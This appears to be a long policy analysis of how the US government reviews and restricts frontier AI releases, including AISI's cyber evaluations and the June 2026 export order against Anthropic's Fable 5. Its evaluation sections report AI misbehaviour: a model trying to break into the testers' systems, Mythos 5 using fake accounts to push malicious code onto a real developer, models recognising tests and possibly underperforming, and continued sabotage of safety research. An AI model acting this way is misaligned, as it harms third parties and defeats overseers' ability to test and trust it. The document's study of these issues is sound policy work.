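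The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weak results on cyber attacks as support for the accusation, presumably because Fable's safeguards hold back its hacking skills and a model that learned from Fable would lack them. K3.1 Pro makes this argument less convincing. Moonshot had it three months after K3, and it solved 90.5 percent of its hacking tasks, so Moonshot evidently had some other way to teach the skill. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips, which would be another explanation for the same progress.

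There is good evidence that the copying happened and that it saved these companies time. Nobody outside the companies can show how much, because that would require training the same model with and without the copied data.

Defending against distillation mostly means watching accounts. The three agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and to share what they find with other developers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This is risky because a developer that wrongly suspects a hospital or an engineering firm would secretly give it worse answers.

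### Models that stay inside the company

A developer often has a finished model for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it. S. 5616 would have allowed a review only before release, so a company could have used a model internally for as long as it liked.

Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from most misuse. A terrorist can't use it, and a Russian-speaking criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model failed. But employees can use it, sometimes in versions without the usual safeguards, because testers need to see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. A spy on the staff could ask the model to find flaws in widely used software and leave with a page of notes, without having to smuggle out a terabyte of weights.

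Distillation creates another gap. Suppose Alder trains an enormous model, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^25 operations. The small model might hack nearly as well as the large one, but it would fall below the bill's threshold, so Alder could sell it without a review. A capability test like the one in Order 14409 would be much better at catching it.

Because the 2024 proposal would have applied from training onward, it would have covered Alder's large model whether or not the company ever sold it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, instead requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

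Requiring permission for internal use would go too far, because developers make many experimental versions of a model and discard most of them. A far less intrusive rule would require developers to notify the government and pass a security inspection before staff first use a model above a set capability level. The inspection would then happen when the weights become worth stealing, which may be months before release.

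## What can a test before release show?

If an inspection begins when a model reaches a set capability level, someone has to measure that level. In the United States, CAISI does much of this work and had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The cyber tests under Order 14409 are classified, so the method is easier to follow in the work of CAISI's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK's science and technology department.

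AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, and tested how well the model could attack computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the tasks and scores and explains their limits.

### Choosing the threat

Testers first define the attack they are worried about, including who the attacker is, what they want, and what help or access they already have. In AISI's main scenario, an attacker has already got into a company's network and wants control of all of it. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones for this scenario. Taking full control requires 32 steps, starting with scouting the network, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

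The choice of scenario limits what a test can show. A model that takes over a simulated office network may still be unable to shut down a simulated power plant, and neither simulation shows what the model can do in biology. A biological test would start from a different scenario, such as a trained scientist trying to make a known pathogen.

### Measuring ability with the safeguards off

Testers then find out what the model can do when it isn't refusing, because someone who steals the weights or finds a jailbreak may get the full ability that refusals hide. AISI therefore disables some safety filters for its misuse tests, as its *Incident Report* explains. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

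AISI began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data, the flag. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

Each exercise tests only one skill, so AISI also ran Mythos Preview through The Last Ones ten times. The model took over the whole network in three of the ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so this is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

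Three successes in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The average number of steps is more informative because it includes progress made in failed attempts. The simulated networks were easy targets, with no human defenders or security software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them.

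### Testing the safeguards

In a separate test, the safeguards stay on and specialists try to get help that the model should refuse. A pass or fail result is not very useful, because the specialists nearly always succeed eventually. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) reported that AISI's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined.

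A better measure is how much work it takes to get around a model's safety rules. The same announcement says the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of doing this, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

A jailbreak that takes an expert several hours to find would be beyond most amateurs. But one person could find it and share it with others, so officials should also ask how quickly the developer would notice a jailbreak in circulation and fix it. AISI's published evaluation of Mythos Preview covers only the model's abilities, and a government would need tests of both abilities and safeguards before it could judge a release.

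### Comparing with a baseline

AISI compared Mythos Preview with earlier models and with the time people would need for the same tasks. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that AISI has run the same cyber tests since 2023, which makes the comparison with earlier models fairly reliable.

Neither comparison measures uplift, because AISI did not compare people working with and without the model. So even this careful evaluation would not have met the baseline test in S. 5616.

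The omission matters less in hacking than in biology, though. When a model can carry out the whole attack, someone with no hacking skill can direct it to do what he could not do himself.

### Deciding what is too dangerous

AISI set no pass mark for Mythos Preview. A licensing office would need one and should set it before the test, because afterward the developer will have money at stake and officials will be tempted to adjust the pass mark to fit the result.

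A rule can look strict and still be weak. Suppose Alder's model passes if it fails to take over the simulated network in all ten attempts. If its true success rate were 5 percent, it would pass more often than not:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

A criminal who turned the same model on 50 similar networks would nevertheless have a 92 percent chance of taking over at least one:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

To be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below 5 percent, testers would need 59 failures in a row. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the illustrative price of $15 per million tokens used earlier, 59 attempts at that limit would cost about $90,000. That is very little for a government, so a small number of attempts is the easiest weakness to fix.

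### Testers may miss what a model can do

Mythos Preview kept improving as AISI let it use more tokens, up to the limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with a higher limit. One attempt at the limit would cost about $1,500 at the same illustrative price. A criminal syndicate with the $1 million budget in RAND's third security level could spend several hundred times that amount on a single target.

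Scores can also be too high because models cheat. When AISI searched its records for cheating, it found attempts by every model it checked. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A model that takes the answer from the testing system has not shown that it can break into the target, though its behavior is worrying for other reasons. Testers have to read the records and throw out such successes.

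To allow for abilities that tests miss, officials usually add a safety margin and treat a model as dangerous when it comes close to the danger threshold, but it is hard to know how wide the margin should be. In November 2025, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Over a year, capabilities would multiply by about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. An official who set a margin in November to cover a year's growth would have needed one more than twice as wide by February.

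### The model changes after release

A test covers one version of a model with one set of tools. Customers then connect the model to their own software, as the Chinese espionage group did with Claude Code in 2025, and no tester can try every combination in advance.

Developers also keep training their models. About a month after the first evaluation, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, according to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). That could be luck, since if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. The result on Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss, because the new version completed it in three of ten attempts and no model had ever finished it before.

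Approval should therefore apply to a particular version, and a large update or an important new tool should lead to another test. CAISI already has a basis for retesting because its voluntary agreements cover assessments both before and after release, according to NIST. The tests also need replacing. Once a model has beaten both simulations, they can no longer distinguish a strong attacker from a stronger one, so AISI plans new simulations with active defenders and security software.

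### Safeguards that pass can fail later

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 after raising concerns that users could get around their safeguards. Other failures attract less attention. In August Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The developer or an outside tester is more likely to catch such a gap by sending the live service weekly test requests than by inspecting the filter once before launch.

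Continued monitoring is the other standard answer, but it may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AISI, reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. These monitors are usually other AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. Checks on customers should be less affected, because a stolen payment card or a run of suspicious requests is visible whatever the model writes.

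### Models that recognize a test

A model may realize that it is being tested and behave differently. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure doesn't mean that the model changed its behavior, and AISI was not measuring hacking skill or knowledge of weapons. But the testers could be sure in very few cases that the model thought the situation was real.

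A model that recognized it was being tested for misuse could perform below its ability on a hacking exercise, or refuse a tester's request that it would grant to a criminal. Either would make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company's own assessment has limitations, including that a model might hide abilities or recognize a test without the company noticing.

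Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but those signs don't always appear. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, notes that Mythos has behaved as if it were in a test without any sign of this in its reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers therefore need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings. They can then change the model's internal activity during a test and see whether its behavior changes. Anthropic ran tests of this kind when it assessed Mythos Preview.

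Models also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that at one point it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI found out on July 28, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

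AISI then recreated the exercise in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to take bad behavior seriously even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. This is good advice because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous.

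Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in the recreated exercise, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. The same problem affects AISI's tests of whether a model that finds sabotage of safety research already under way will continue it. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, and the later Opus 4.7 never did. AISI urged caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognize tests.

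### Little time and little access

Outside testers often see a model only days before its release. Apollo Research received one version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model readily recognized tests. Apollo had almost no time for the further experiments needed to work around that problem.

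Good evidence on biology takes even longer. The largest laboratory trial of uplift ran for eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, so it would not fit into the 30 days that Order 14409 allows and would barely fit into the 90 days that S. 5616 allows for a first review. An office that wanted such evidence would have to start the trial during training, on an unfinished version of the model, or rely on written tests and expert opinion before release and run the trial afterward.

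Developers can also withdraw voluntary access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, and only American organizations tested it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model around the same time, although it had suspended its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident.

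AISI resumed most of its work around October 1, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a model without that access may do worse in the test than in a criminal's hands.

### Outside checks on a developer's own case

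An outside reviewer can also assess a company's argument that a model is safe, without running new tests. The evaluation group METR did this with the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Misalignment differs from misuse, but a government relying on a developer's account of weapons risks would face many of the same difficulties.

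Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion based on limited ability also becomes weaker with each new model.

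The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even this limited access mattered, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

METR had much fuller access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will automate research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot check this properly because the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in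 October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence on the ground that it could help competitors.

A government reviewer could see such secrets without publishing them, which is an advantage over a private reviewer. But it should also be free to publish its verdict, as METR was when it concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support the company's claim of very low risk (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Reviews after release can also use evidence that no test before release can provide. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, it could take into account that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

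### What a pass and a fail justify

A successful attack in a capability test is strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. A model cannot complete a 32-step attack by luck, so once testers have ruled out cheating, three successes in ten attempts are enough to establish that it has the ability. That result justifies guarding the weights more closely, testing the safeguards harder and warning the people who defend likely targets. It doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-defended bank, and whether to block a release also depends on the safeguards and on what rival models already offer.

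A pass justifies much less confidence, because it means only that particular testers, with a limited budget and a few weeks, did not find the danger in one version. That can be enough for a hosted model if the developer keeps monitoring how customers use it and testers return to test it again. Publishing the weights requires a much wider safety margin, because the result must then hold for years, even as people build new tools. Officials could reasonably ask that an open-weight model stay well below the danger threshold even after testers have retrained it for the dangerous task.

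## What has the government done so far to control releases?

In June 2026 the Trump administration tried two very different ways of controlling the release of AI models. On June 2 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary reviews, and on June 12 the administration issued an export order that led Anthropic to shut down two models. Since then, developers have had to guess how voluntary the reviews are.

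### Executive Order 14409

On May 21, Trump rejected a slightly stricter version of the order hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI czar, had raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order allows 30. Some people in the industry wanted 14. The versions are otherwise so similar that BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won little more than a delay.

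The text in the Federal Register sets out four steps:

1. Agencies led by the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
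4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press reports often treat them as a wait before public release. Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier sections, gives the government a model on March 1 and its partners get it on March 31. The order doesn't limit the time between the partner release and the public one, so if the partners need six weeks to repair the flaws they find, the public launch would slip to mid-May.

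The benchmark tests only hacking, so only CAISI's separate agreements would cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

In section 3(c), the order promises not to create a license, but this only prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for one. It doesn't stop them from using other laws, and the order's final section preserves the powers that agencies already have. Trump gave up very little with this promise because, as the law and policy journal Just Security points out, he could not have created a license this way without invoking a statute that allows one, and he invoked none.

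The Congressional Research Service is concerned that a major developer might decline to take part, that the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find the danger. The order also provides no new money. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws and fixes, but the department had not specifically requested funds for one.

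### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to work out the details of the framework. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline, but the White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

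Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so companies without an invitation could not learn what was in it. Officials and companies had discussed open-source models, but Axios could not find out what they had decided or whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic points that outsiders did not know, such as which models it covers.

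It makes sense to keep the benchmark itself secret, because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service might learn what the NSA considers a serious attack. But this doesn't explain why the government would hide the length of a review, the qualifications of a trusted partner, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with the NSA. None of these details would help a hacker, and a start-up about to train its first large model needs to know them.

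Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagined a president giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Nobody has reported anything like that, but it would be hard to detect without published criteria.

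Another weakness is that the NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes having research centers that work under federal contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Publishing criteria would cost almost nothing. Using the research centers would give developers a more neutral examiner, but many of the centers depend on the Defense Department, which also runs the NSA.

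Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### From Mythos to the letter of June 12

Security officials were uneasy about Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. In April the company had given Mythos, its best model for hacking, to 12 American partners through a program called Glasswing, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. About 40 more American companies then got access. Foreign organizations asked for access next, and the government approved a list of 111 organizations, many overseas.

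Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. But the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls.

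On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and nobody had objected. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) quotes another person as saying the government had approved the launch. Since no formal approval process existed, "approved" may have meant only that nobody objected.

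Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable's filters and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

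Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both versions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The letter's license requirement extended to foreign nationals in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both versions for everyone by about 10 p.m.

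### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Sacks gave the fullest version of the officials' case the next day, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner that both sides trusted had found a way around the barrier between a consumer product and the hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. According to Sacks, officials then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as the company had fixed the flaw.

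Sacks argued that any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because it had asked the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. One official said the government left other companies alone because their models did not reach the bar Mythos had set.

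Anthropic denied that the technique gave access to Mythos's special abilities. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The model had found a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the threat. The company also said that testers, including American and British officials, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

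Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in the company's own tests. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that Amazon's researchers also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

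Anthropic has the better case on how dangerous this jailbreak was, because an attacker could get the same help from Kimi K2.7 and would gain almost nothing by tricking Fable. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the government's response was out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. The main reservation is that Anthropic itself made the comparison with other models.

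The officials' stronger argument is that on that Friday they knew a filter had failed on a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and they could not tell within a few hours whether a worse failure would soon follow. Pausing Fable for a weekend while both sides studied the report would have harmed Anthropic much less than what followed. But fixing the filter took more than two weeks, so Anthropic could meet the 90-minute deadline to "fix or withdraw" only by withdrawing the model.

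Officials also gave other reasons for the order. One told Axios' *Scoop* that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. A better filter for Fable would not address weak government networks or a leak from a Mythos partner.

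Some people suspected that the June letter was revenge. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case about those actions, describes the government's record justifying them as "slim". Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the letter, but Hegseth made that harder to believe by celebrating the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

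### How the ban ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Lutnick first eased the restrictions in a second letter on June 26. It exempted Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, for organizations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown explains that the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic.

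Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using it, and many of those users were defending important systems. Vetting customers can replace some of the protection that filters provide. The senators' tiered licenses were based on the same reasoning.

Lutnick kept the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

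The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable was available again the next day. The government has not published a list of conditions. Most of the public information comes from Anthropic, which describes a new filter and a set of promises.

The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases and passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. That figure doesn't show how well the filter would block a new technique. The filter also blocks more innocent programming requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If they thought this of the old safeguards too, the government's own testers seem to have been less alarmed than the officials who ordered the ban.

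Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for government testing. The company presented these as voluntary commitments that built on earlier work. But in his June 26 letter, Lutnick had mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" just before granting the exemption, so the promises appear to be at least partly a condition of getting the models back.

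Lutnick publicly announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He did not describe the cooperation as voluntary.

### OpenAI's limited launch and later releases

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats this sequence as a license in all but name.

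*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, had reached a similar conclusion on the day of the limited launch. The paper's author had argued when Trump signed the order that the voluntary program would really be involuntary preapproval.

The description fits the most capable models fairly well. An administration official had told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, which is close to an unwritten licensing rule. But OpenAI could legally have refused the request and launched on June 26, which a real licensing rule would not have allowed. It would have risked Lutnick sending it a letter too, and few companies would have taken that risk two weeks after the Fable shutdown.

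Google said on July 21 that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. No second order like the one against Anthropic has come to light, though the department sends such orders in private letters. The August framework may restrict sharing with foreign governments, a question Conner raises. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before releasing it, but nobody has shown that the framework was the reason.

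### Is using a model an export?

The government's legal case for the June letter has several steps, all of them necessary. The first concerns the type of letter, known as an is-informed letter. BIS has often sent these to chip companies, usually to require a license for sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the tool is not new but calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

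Lutnick cited two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The act also requires agencies to consult one another and give public notice when identifying such technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on June 18, members of the House asked whether the department had followed this process.

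The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mythos's hacking abilities make that concern reasonable, but it is much harder to explain why a rule about those services should stop a Canadian programmer from using Fable.

Both powers apply only to exports, re-exports or transfers of a controlled item. So the department has to identify what the item is and show that a foreign user receives it. There are three candidates:

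| Possible controlled item | Foreign persons who would need a license | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Employees who can handle the weights, and anyone who gets a copy | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for breaking into a system | Users who receive those answers | Most answers are harmless, and the letter did not single out any |
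| Access to the running model | Every user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

The weights are the easiest case. Export law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. Under the deemed export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Letting a French engineer at Anthropic work directly with the weights could plausibly count as an export to France. But the researchers needed to repair the safeguards might be foreign nationals, as Rozenshtein notes, so this part of the ban could delay the fix.

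The AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced category for weights would not have covered customers either.

The government could more promisingly argue that Fable's answers are exports. If Fable sent a Russian officer working code for attacking a power company, information useful for an attack would have left the country. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers such answers. But the ban also covered foreign users' harmless requests, such as for a recipe or a translation. The department would have to argue that the filters were too unreliable to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and that argument depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

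The letter went further and treated access itself as the export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches export law considerably. A customer sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release. BIS also published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export law. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to bring such use under export controls.

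The government's best reply may be that foreign customers can use their access to distill the model. The Harvard essay responds by comparing model access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to something like the original source code. If the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distilling a model probably doesn't make giving access to it one either.

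A weakness of the comparison is that distillation is cheap and, if the agencies' September advisory is right, already widespread. A court might find that worrying, but the text of the law would still have to cover the concern. A theory based on distillation would also fit a customer who asked a million questions much better than one who asked ten.

Anthropic might have had two further defenses. The first is that export rules exempt software that a company has made widely available, though this exemption fits published weights much better than a model that customers can use but not copy. The second is the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as speech. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

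Bullock's judgment seems right for ordinary customers. The letter was defensible for foreign employees with access to the weights, and perhaps for a narrow class of dangerous answers. It was hardest to justify for foreign customers who only sent questions and read replies, the group it affected most.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied to them. Legion said it had instantly lost the tool at the center of its development work and could never recover the lost time, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing, among other things, that the department had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act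 allows.

The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, notes the dismissal. No judge decided whether using a model counts as an export, so Lutnick can make the same argument in another letter.

The same thing could easily happen again. A ban that lasts two or three weeks will usually end before a court can rule on it, and the developer has strong reasons to negotiate instead of suing. Anthropic needed its models back and had confidentially filed for a public share offering. A customer like Legion has less to fear from the government, but it loses its reason to sue as soon as the model is available again.

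### Speed, standards and appeal

The government can act quickly against a model that runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call, whereas a first review alone could have lasted 90 days under S. 5616, the senators' 2024 bill. The faster response would be much better if a jailbreak were letting criminals shut down hospitals.

The department acted quickly but very imprecisely. It wanted to keep foreigners from using one model's hacking skills, but Americans ended up unable to use either model for anything. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos while they were using it to repair their own software. An official with clear power to impose conditions could have ordered Anthropic to send every security-related request to Opus 4.8 until it had improved the filter. Customers would have kept using the model for everything else, and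 the government would have had time to check Amazon's report.

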